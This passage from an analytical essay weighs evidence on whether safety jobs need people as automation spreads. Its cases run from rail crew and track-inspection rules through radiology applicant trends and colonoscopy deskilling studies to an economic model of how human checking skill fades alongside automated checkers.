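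EASA set a harder test than the American task force had. In 1981 the task force could compare two crew sizes, each with millions of flights, and it accepted the smaller crew when it found no clear difference. No airline flies large passenger jets with one pilot, so EASA had to rely on research and analysis, and it treated a lack of proof as a reason to wait. That seems right, because two pilots could still check each other after the flight engineer was removed, while a pilot flying alone could fall asleep without anyone noticing.

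The pilots' side also uses weak statistics. A white paper published on Cleared to Dream, a website that presents the pilots' union's case, estimates that 99.9994% of in-flight malfunctions do not end in an accident when pilots intervene, and credits teams of at least two pilots with about 50 million of these outcomes. Since there were always at least two pilots, the figure can't show how often one pilot would have been enough.

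### Two people on a freight train

American freight trains usually run with a driver and a conductor. In 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration made two people the general minimum in its rule *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*. The rule exempts certain one-person operations that pose no significant risk. For others, a railway has to show that one person would be at least as safe as two. Luczak's *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions* quotes a trade editor who thinks this makes one-person trains extremely difficult, if not impossible, to run.

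The government relied partly on intuition. When the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the rule, Secretary Pete Buttigieg said "common sense" called for at least two people on trains that can be over three miles long. According to the radio station WDEZ, the rule also followed public anger over the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, which released hazardous chemicals. But that train had three people on board, so the accident is poor evidence for a minimum of two. A conductor may be more useful after a derailment, when someone has to walk back along the train while the driver stays in contact with the dispatcher.

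Railways challenged the rule in court, arguing that the FRA had exceeded its powers, lacked accident data and ignored the savings they would lose. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one on 11 August 2026 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. FRA*. The railways had cited a recommendation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, to collect more data. The judges replied that the NTSB had never told the FRA to wait for the data before regulating, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. That headline is wrong, as the court rejected the challenge.

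So the rule still stands after a change of government. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, the drivers' union, thanked the Trump administration for defending a rule that its predecessor had written. The National Taxpayers Union opposes the rule, arguing that one-person crews have been operating safely and that no substantial data show a need for two. The court's decision doesn't settle that argument, because an agency can act lawfully on incomplete evidence.

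The arbitrators of 1963 let freight trains run without a fireman partly because a brakeman was usually in the cab with the driver. Removing the conductor leaves the driver alone in the cab, so the railways can't justify it simply by citing the firemen as a precedent.

### Inspecting track by machine

Track inspectors look for faults that could cause an accident. Federal rules require a visual inspection twice a week on most busy American lines, either on foot or from a vehicle. Railways also use track geometry systems, which use lasers and cameras mounted on a locomotive or rail car. The industry group GoRail (2025) points out that these systems have the advantage of measuring the track under the weight of a loaded train.

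The instruments measure the distance between the rails, how far each rail dips or bends sideways, the difference in height between the two rails, and how quickly that difference changes along the track. They also calculate the highest safe speed on a curve. Each class of track has its own speed limit. A fault that forces trains to slow to the limit for a lower class counts as a geometry defect, or a "multiclass" defect if the track has to drop two or more classes.

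Geometry is only part of a track's condition. Federal standards also cover blocked drains, vegetation, rotten ties, loose fastenings and worn switch parts, any of which an inspector may see before the rails move out of position. *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), the FRA's proposal to require more geometry measurement, says the technology is not a substitute for visual inspection. Unions make the same point, especially about switches. But machines may eventually find some of the faults that now require an inspector, because railways are also developing cameras that examine the track and systems that grade ties.

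From 2018 the large freight railways tested whether frequent automated measurement could justify fewer visual inspections. The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) told Congress that no derailments related to track geometry had occurred on the test lines. That was encouraging but limited, because several railways never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results can't show what happens when inspectors come less often. The agency's 2023 report to Congress reached no definitive conclusions, according to Vantuono's *FRA to Congress*, and a working group of railways, unions and officials met 11 times without agreeing.

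The railways emphasise that geometry defects fell during the tests. The unions question how effective the technology was and worry about faults it does not measure. Both can be right. Suppose 100 miles of track develop one geometry defect a month, and the railway repairs every defect it finds. A measuring run every three months finds three defects per 100 miles, while a monthly run finds one. The measured defect rate falls by two-thirds even though the track deteriorates as fast as before. Measuring more often still helps, because the average defect goes unnoticed for two weeks instead of six, but the benefit would be just as large if inspectors still came twice a week.

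### What the railways asked for and got

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) for permission to inspect less often. The FRA (2025) granted part of the request that December, for five years.

| | Railways' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections, now twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry measurement | Monthly | Monthly |
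| Time to deal with a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to deal with a multiclass defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| If defects exceed the limits | Return to normal inspections after two months | Return to normal inspections the next week |

The railways wanted to cut visual inspections from 104 a year to 24, and the FRA allowed a cut to 52. If inspectors always notice a loose fastening, it goes undetected for an average of just under two days under the normal rule, three and a half days under the FRA's waiver, and more than a week under the railways' proposal. The Long Island Rail Road has inspected weekly under a similar waiver dating from 1974, with quarterly measurements by a staffed geometry car.

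The limits are 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 multiclass defects per 100 miles tested. The FRA's own survey cars found 4.5 geometry faults per 100 miles in the first eleven months of 2024 (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024). The two rates may not count faults in the same way, and the survey cars cover other railways and lines, but the comparison suggests that the limit of 2.0 is a real constraint. Fewer faults count as defects when the speed limit is lower, so the agency also barred railways from lowering it just before a measuring run and raising it again afterwards without making repairs.

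Union Pacific and BNSF started using the waiver in spring 2026, CSX in July and Norfolk Southern in August, according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) described automated inspection as a complement to visual inspection, but the waiver lets railways halve visual inspections. The FRA will consider further cuts after the first year.

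The waiver does not protect inspectors' jobs. FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks* reports that the FRA, under the previous administration, had proposed a rule to keep automated inspection from eliminating those jobs. Railways say they will send inspectors to higher-risk places, but the waiver does not require this.

The waiver gives railways a practical reason to keep their inspectors. If defects exceed either limit, the railway has to resume inspecting twice a week from the following Sunday. A group of lines that needs 20 inspectors under the normal rule might manage with ten under the waiver, but the railway could not hire and train another ten in a few days. It would have to keep them on other work nearby or rely on overtime when the track is in worse condition. The FRA could require each railway to show that it has enough qualified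 people to resume twice-weekly inspections.

### Tests for a claim that a job needs a person

The number of defects each method finds is weak evidence of whether a job needs a person, because people and machines may find the same defects. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* relays BNSF's claim that its test programme was ten times more effective than yard inspections at finding brake defects. We can't tell from that figure how many of the inspectors' finds the machines would have missed. Suppose machines find 200 defects and people find 20. If the machines also found 19 of those 20, the people added one. If the machines found only two of them, the people added 18, and some of those may be the most dangerous. The track waiver should make it possible to check this overlap, because railways must report each defect's type and location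 and whether a person or a machine found it, and the FRA plans to publish the reports.

A job may also be unnecessary only while the equipment works. Under the firemen's award, some yard crews could do without a fireman only if the locomotive had a working dead-man control, which stops the train when the driver lets go (*Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.*, D.C. Circuit, 1969). An employer that wants to remove workers should be able to say what happens when the equipment replacing them breaks down, and who will still know how to do the work. Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they don't practise applies here too.

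Unions that want an extra crew member should have to show that this person steps in when the driver breaks the rules. In *Safety Recommendation R-85-52* (1985), the NTSB wrote that it had investigated more than 30 major railway accidents since 1971 involving problems such as unqualified drivers, or unassertive or poorly trained crew members who failed to act when the driver broke the rules. A second person who defers to the driver is not much of a safeguard. Better training might fix this, and it would be a more convincing demand than an extra post alone.

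Some jobs matter because they prepare people for more senior ones. Locomotive firemen became drivers, and copilots become captains. An airline that removed the second pilot would need another way to give pilots enough experience to fly alone, and any estimate of its savings should subtract the cost of doing so.

Job guarantees can help distinguish concerns about safety from concerns about jobs. If a union drops its safety objection once every member has a guaranteed income, the objection was probably about jobs, but if it still objects, the safety argument deserves more attention. Employers can face a similar test. A railway that says automation will free its inspectors for more valuable work should be willing to guarantee them that work for a few years.

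## Radiologists after the forecast that AI would replace them

Firemen and flight engineers lost jobs that their unions had called essential to safety. By contrast, the number of radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, has grown since 2016, when a leading AI researcher said people should stop training them. Their case helps test whether a forecast of automation can by itself cause a profession to shrink.

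### The forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he then added that "it might be ten years". Later accounts often leave out this qualification.

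The economist Gans, who was in the audience, recalls no objection from the other speakers on stage. In Gans's view, Hinton had the expertise to judge whether AI could do the diagnostic task, but his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on many things outside that expertise.

Hinton has since withdrawn part of the forecast. In 2025 he admitted he had focused too narrowly on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called it "a bad prediction". He said that cheaper reading had led doctors to order more scans, and that his idea of the job came from a former student who interpreted scans all day and never talked to patients. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but doesn't know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists.

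### Did students stay away?

Surveys suggest that AI puts some medical students off radiology, but few of the respondents were likely to become radiologists anyway. Only 34 of the 476 students in Saudi Arabia surveyed for *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2020) named radiology as their first choice. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* covers 101 students in São Paulo, of whom 26 had considered radiology. Eleven of those 26 (42%) had dropped the idea because of AI, but with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to 60%. Nearly two-thirds of the 101 students said they knew little about new AI technologies.

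Another survey, *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, asked 281 students whether AI would change their choice of specialty. About 10% said it would and 34% said perhaps. Only 70 of them would have chosen radiology anyway, so most of the answers came from students who would not have entered the field. Those who did want radiology were more hesitant than the rest.

Applications are better evidence than survey answers because applicants are choosing a career. American doctors enter specialty training through a national match, which pairs applicants with programmes using both sides' rankings. The table covers all entry routes into diagnostic radiology. Figures up to 2021 come from APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, and later figures are the sums of the separate routes listed by the trade site AuntMinnie (2026).

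| Year | Places offered | Filled in the match | Unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 1,089 | 10 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 1,099 | 18 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 1,111 | 35 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 1,122 | 17 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1,154 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 1,176 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 1,182 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,236 | 1,216 | 20 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 1,238 | 30 |

Hinton's remark did not visibly drive people away from radiology. *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, reports that competition for training places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018 and followed no consistent trend afterwards. Even in 2020, the worst year in the table, programmes filled 97% of their places.

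Stopping radiology training, as Hinton advised, would have done more damage than students' fears did. About 4,400 people started in radiology between 2018 and 2021. Training takes five or six years, so most of them should have qualified by now, and without them the country's shortage of radiologists would be worse. The FAA made a similar mistake when it hired too few air traffic controllers.

Interest has fallen more recently. According to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), the number of people who ranked programmes on the main route into diagnostic radiology fell from 2,014 in 2023 to 1,759 in 2025. It fell again to 1,741 in 2026. APDR's preliminary figures, which count everyone who applied, show a 15.5% fall in diagnostic radiology applicants between 2023 and 2026, compared with 1.9% across all specialties.

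Francis Deng, a radiologist and former board member of the organisation that runs the match, offered two explanations in 2025 for the fall in applications. Students were unsure how AI would affect the specialty, and the fierce competition of 2023 may have deterred weaker candidates. Deng expected applications to recover once students noticed that places had become easier to get. They had not recovered by 2026, which slightly favours the first explanation.

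APDR counted 14% more applicants in 2026 than in 2023 to interventional radiology, where doctors carry out procedures guided by images. This may be because students who feared software that reads images moved towards hands-on work. But the increase was only 63 people, while diagnostic radiology lost several hundred applicants, and interest in interventional radiology was already growing.

The drop in applications has barely affected the supply of radiologists, because there were far more applicants than training places. In 2026 there were still 1.6 applicants for each place on the main route. A profession with surplus applicants can lose many of them and still fill every place, although the remaining applicants may be weaker. Truck driving, where Salman found signs that workers were staying away, has no such surplus.

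### Pay, vacancies and workload

Radiologists' average pay rose from roughly $350,000 in 2015 to $571,000 in 2025, not adjusted for inflation. The first figure is derived from Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, and the second comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). In May 2026 employers had 7,469 openings for radiologists, including 1,470 that had been unfilled for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists grew by about 10% over ten years, but caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

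Young doctors kept filling the radiology training places and the workforce grew, so pay was more likely high because demand rose faster than programmes could train people. High pay alone would not show that the forecast had failed, because it can also mean that young people are avoiding a trade, as with the teamsters.

Britain is also short of radiologists. *Long-term trends and projections of CT and MRI utilization* cites a 2025 census by the Royal College of Radiologists that put the shortfall at 32% and projected that it would reach 40% by 2030. Demand for imaging there was growing more than twice as fast as the workforce.

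### Why better tools did not reduce the work

Hinton's forecast was about machine ability, but law and liability also keep radiologists in their jobs. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration has much stricter requirements for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. Autonomous software must reject any image it can't read reliably, such as a blurred one. Mousa adds that malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. A hospital that let software sign reports could therefore lose both payment and insurance.

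The tools also saved less time than their test scores suggested. Most of the tools Mousa describes look for one finding in one type of scan, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. Radiologists have to check whether each alert is real. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, said this can slow the work down, according to Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

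Where technology did save time, doctors ordered more scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more on CT scans within a year. American hospitals made the same change in the early 2000s, and the median wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. Mousa reports that no radiologists were laid off.

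Suppose a hospital's radiologists read 100,000 scans a year at ten minutes each, or 1,000,000 minutes in total. Software then cuts the reading time to eight minutes, and the number of scans rises to 125,000:

125,000 × 8 = 1,000,000 minutes.

The software has cut reading time per scan by 20%, but the radiologists spend as many hours reading as before. A 25% rise in scans is enough to cancel the saving.

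In a 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Mousa, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If that other work grows in step with the number of scans, a much smaller increase in scans keeps radiologists fully occupied than if they only read images.

| Cut in reading time per scan | Growth in scans that keeps reading hours constant | Growth that keeps total hours constant, if reading is 36% of the job |
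|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 8% |
| 44% | 79% | 19% |
| 90% | 900% | 48% |
| 100% | No growth is enough | 56% |

Even if software did all the reading, as in the last row, growth like that of 2000 to 2008 would still keep the radiologists busy. But the 36% figure comes from hospital staff in 2012, and some radiologists do little except read. Jeff Chang, who now runs an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez he had read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. For someone in that job, the middle column is more accurate, and the growth it requires quickly becomes impossible.

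Hospitals also need people to take the extra scans. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market its size. The hospital group UCSF now trains some of its own employees for the job in 18 months. It pays $15,000 for each place, although the qualification is also useful to rival hospitals. Jones worries that AI may take over the routine work that beginners used to learn from.

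### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides the best evidence on how many readers AI can replace. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

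Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the false-positive rate among the first 80,033 women was 1.5% in both groups.

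The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), but the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. A clear fall would have been stronger evidence of benefit, because it would have shown that some of the extra cancers detected would otherwise have surfaced soon afterwards. The trial still supports the weaker claim that using fewer readers did not lead to more missed cancers.

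A screening service that needs 20 full-time readers would need about 11 if AI cut the reading workload by 44%. If the service were as short-staffed as British radiology in general, it would have between 13 and 14, so AI would turn its shortage into a small surplus. But this applies only to reading mammograms. Women with suspicious results still need further scans and biopsies, and finding more cancers adds to that work.

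The Swedish method can't cut reading by more than half, because one radiologist still looks at every mammogram. It would save even less reading in the United States, where one reader is already the norm. Further savings would require removing the last reader, which the trial did not test. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening records, found that the software version used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If radiologists had looked only at mammograms with that score, they would have missed the other 12.9%. A newer version raised the share to 93.5%, which weakens the case for keeping the last reader but does not eliminate it.

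### Stronger systems and the next trainees

Gans takes comfort from the case. Radiology looked unusually easy to automate, so its survival suggests that other professions are safer than people feared. That inference is reasonable for the narrow tools hospitals have used so far, but weaker for more capable ones. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies physician labour markets, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs were reasonably safe in the medium run, but made a similar exception for AI that could do every part of a job.

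By 2026 Hinton's technical forecast looked much better than his advice. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes AI that matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared in the following years, while the first human reader caught 43.7%, but it raised slightly more false alarms. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate it because the new images differed from the earlier ones. Hospitals will need people who can notice such problems, though probably fewer than they now employ to read scans.

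If the limits of AI no longer protect radiologists' work reading scans, payment rules and liability matter more. Governments and insurers could change both faster than a student can qualify. Someone who won a training place in March 2026 will finish in 2031 or 2032, about twice the wait in the earlier career-horizon example, and will then need the job to last for decades. Radiologists' very high pay makes that risk more worth taking than it would be in nursing or trucking.

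Students did not turn away from radiology in large numbers in the 2026 match. The number of applicants on the main route fell by only 1%, and programmes filled 98% of all diagnostic places. But those students applied in 2025, before most of the past year's progress in AI. The March 2027 match will be a better test. A sharp rise in unfilled places would be a clearer warning than another small drop in applicants, because it would mean radiology was running out of people willing to train.

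## Endoscopists and airline pilots: staff who stay but lose practice

The number of radiologists has held up, but that doesn't show how well they would read scans if the software failed. Researchers have tested how well two other groups perform without automation: endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, and airline pilots. Automation now does part of the work that used to keep both groups in practice.

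### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Detection software analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a growth.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before, and in 22.4% of those they did with the software off (145 of 648) in the three months after. The centres were in a trial that automatically turned the software on some days and off on others, so the endoscopists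 still did nearly half their colonoscopies without it.

Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The fall of 6.0 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the true figure could be from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The patients may have changed in ways that the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without software, rose from 795 to 1,382. For 37% of those done without software, the researchers did not know why the patient had come. They also had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking.

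Some of the fall may be due to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, at 12.1 points from 39.7% and 8.4 points from 29.4%. The other two centres started at about 22% and fell by roughly one and four points.

With the software, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. An earlier randomised trial had found that this software raises detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, the same patients would have had an unaided rate of about 21% (25.3 ÷ 1.2), close to the 22.4% observed without the software. On that reading, the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, and the endoscopists had lost no skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit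 because the endoscopists in them had also become worse at working without it. The Polish data are consistent with both explanations.

Even if the endoscopists did get worse, they may have been searching less actively on the days without the software rather than losing skill. They may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen. An experiment cited in the study found that endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had the software. Three months of part-time software use is also a short time in which to forget something practised for 27 years. The distinction matters to an employer because attention might recover within days, whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

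In a letter of the same title to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They considered this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

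### Studies that found no decline

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. Two other studies looked for a similar loss of skill in colonoscopy and did not find one.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| When they worked without software | On alternate days, while still using it | After researchers had removed it | In rooms without it, over three years |
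| Measure | Adenomas of any size | Polyps of at least 5 mm | Adenomas of any size |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Norwegian trial, which covered 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial had a detection rate of 28.3% at the start, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after its removal.

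This result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. For the experienced group, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These endoscopists also found no more with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced group gained about a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Counting polyps of at least 5 mm would also miss a decline in finding smaller ones. The Polish endoscopists may have missed more of these smaller polyps, since they found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

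Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the effect fades once the software is gone. That would be good news for a hospital that gives up the software, but not for one where it suddenly fails, because endoscopists there would be in the same position as those in Poland.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese hospital that had installed the detection software in half its examination rooms. Endoscopists who started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving in the rooms without it, while the others' rates did not change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called this reassuring but noted that it came from a single hospital and that developers of the software were on the research team. The editorial also wrongly said that the fall in detection rates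 in the Polish study was largest among less experienced endoscopists, when that study included none.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, saw a different danger in the Japanese data. Endoscopists had found more high-grade adenomas and more cancers without the software, so it might be distracting them with trivial growths. The evidence on high-grade adenomas is weak. Each group had 2,356 patients, and *Reply to Henry and East* gives counts of 79 without the software and 72 with it. The percentages differ more (4.6% and 3.0%), apparently because they are shares of all the growths found, and the software helped find many small ones. The difference in cancers, 31 without the software and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. Okumura's group replied that these tumours averaged 20.6 mm across, large enough that the software should make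 little difference, so the two groups of patients had probably differed.

Researchers know little about endoscopists who learn with the software from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that such trainees later did better on quality measures, but the study covered only six endoscopists. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials, names trainees' unaided performance after training as the priority for future research.

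Unaided practice is becoming rare in some places. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' hospital system. About three-quarters used the AI tool in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. Endoscopists in the Polish and Japanese studies did far more unaided work, so neither study shows what happens when unaided work nearly disappears.

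### Flying by hand

Aviation regulators have worried about lost practice for longer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises the research and the official response. In a 2010 study, airline pilots who had flown more recently handled the aircraft better by hand in simulator tests. A 2016 study tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

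A 2014 simulator study assessed pilots' control of the aircraft separately from the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of its position. Pilots who relied on automation had kept their control skills better than their cognitive ones. This agrees with a 1998 general review of skill loss, which found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. Finding adenomas on a screen is mostly cognitive work, so how well pilots keep their control skills is a poor guide to how well endoscopists will keep their ability to find adenomas.

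These studies are ten to sixteen years old, and the two on recent flying only observed pilots' habits. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, which would produce the same pattern even if practice had no effect.

In January 2013 the FAA cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include hand flying in ordinary flights as well as in training. A joint working group of officials and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to monitor automation could still fly by hand. The agency was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand, so it couldn't tell whether airlines were following its advice. The audit is too old to show what the FAA measures today.

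Under a rule still in force in September 2026, pilots may not fly for an airline unless they have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. If a pilot flies by hand for three minutes after each take-off and three minutes before each landing, this minimum amounts to 18 minutes of hand flying in 90 days, whereas reactor operators need at least 56 hours on shift each quarter. Pilots on short routes pass the minimum within days, so it matters mainly to those who are returning from leave or who fly long routes, where landings are few and several pilots share them.

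The three-landing rule also focuses on take-off and landing, when pilots use the control skills that seem to last longest. It doesn't require them to practise navigating or diagnosing a fault without the automation. They may get that practice in simulator training, but the landing count doesn't measure it.

### Why a careful employer lets skill fade

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, of the research organisation Redwood Research, also offer an economic model of why an organisation might allow this. In the model, people and an automated checker look for the same kind of error. The organisation knows that skill fades and that the checker sometimes fails. It chooses how much practice and training to pay for, aiming to minimise the combined cost of this upkeep and missed errors.

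The model measures checking ability with an index called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good work wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches half of all errors and wrongly flags 5% of good work has a d′ of 0 + 1.645. When people and the checker contribute independent evidence, their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

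d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

Gan and Gan set the baseline, which is what people could notice without special training, at 0.25. The weakest checker in their illustration adds 2.25 and the strongest adds 16. The table uses their formula to show how many of 1,000 errors an organisation catches if it raises its staff's skill from 3 to 4, while still wrongly flagging 5% of good work.

| Checker | Errors caught with skill of 3 | Errors caught with skill of 4 | Gain |
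|---|---|---|---|
| None, because it has failed | 563 | 662 | 99 |
| Weakest | 758 | 817 | 59 |
| Strongest | 997 | 998 | 1 |

The extra skill costs the same in each row, but it catches 59 more errors with the weakest checker and only one more with the strongest, because there is almost nothing left to find. Skill is still valuable when the checker fails, but the organisation expects that to happen only a fifth of the time, so it cuts back on practice when it buys a better checker.

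Gan and Gan calculate how far an organisation would cut back with each of three checkers if the checker worked for a long time and then failed.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
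| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These numbers are illustrative because Gan and Gan chose the inputs, such as a 15% loss of skill per period, and did not estimate them from any workplace. A period could be a month or a year. The important result is that the organisation with the best checker performs worst on the day the checker fails, even if it employs as many people as the others.

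That organisation pays for all the harm its errors cause, and over the long run it misses only 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Its choice is good for an employer that cares only about the total, but worse for a patient examined during a failure.

Real employers often have more reason to keep too little skill, because patients, passengers or insurers bear part of the harm from a missed error. In the illustration, if an organisation with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. Errors may also be more common during failures, for instance when a change to the system disables the checker and introduces new faults.

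A regulator could deal with this by setting a minimum share of errors that every organisation must always be able to catch without its checker. The illustration suggests this need not cost much. If the minimum were half of all errors, the cost per period for the organisation with the strongest checker would rise by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807. That is still well below the 1.203 for an organisation with the middle checker, so an employer could meet the minimum and keep most of its savings from buying a better checker.

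While the checker is down, an organisation can also have reviewers flag work more readily. If they wrongly flag 20% of good work instead of 5%, the organisation with the strongest checker catches 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure, up from 21.5%. In colonoscopy, this might mean removing more harmless growths, which is tolerable for a week but not for a year.

The argument assumes that people and checkers are substitutes. Some tools make expertise more valuable because only an expert can interpret their output, and improving such a tool might lead an employer to train more. Most detection software seems closer to a substitute, since it marks the same growths the endoscopist is looking for.

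### How large a reserve to hold

An employer might plan to retrain people after the automation fails. In the illustration, training starts to help in the next period, but learning or relearning a job usually takes longer than that, and the staff's skill keeps fading in the meantime.

Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to take effect. If it starts at exactly 1, it will have 0.9 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To have 1 left after three periods, it needs a starting skill reserve *S* such that

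*S* × 0.9³ = 1, so *S* = 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1 ÷ 0.729 ≈ 1.372.

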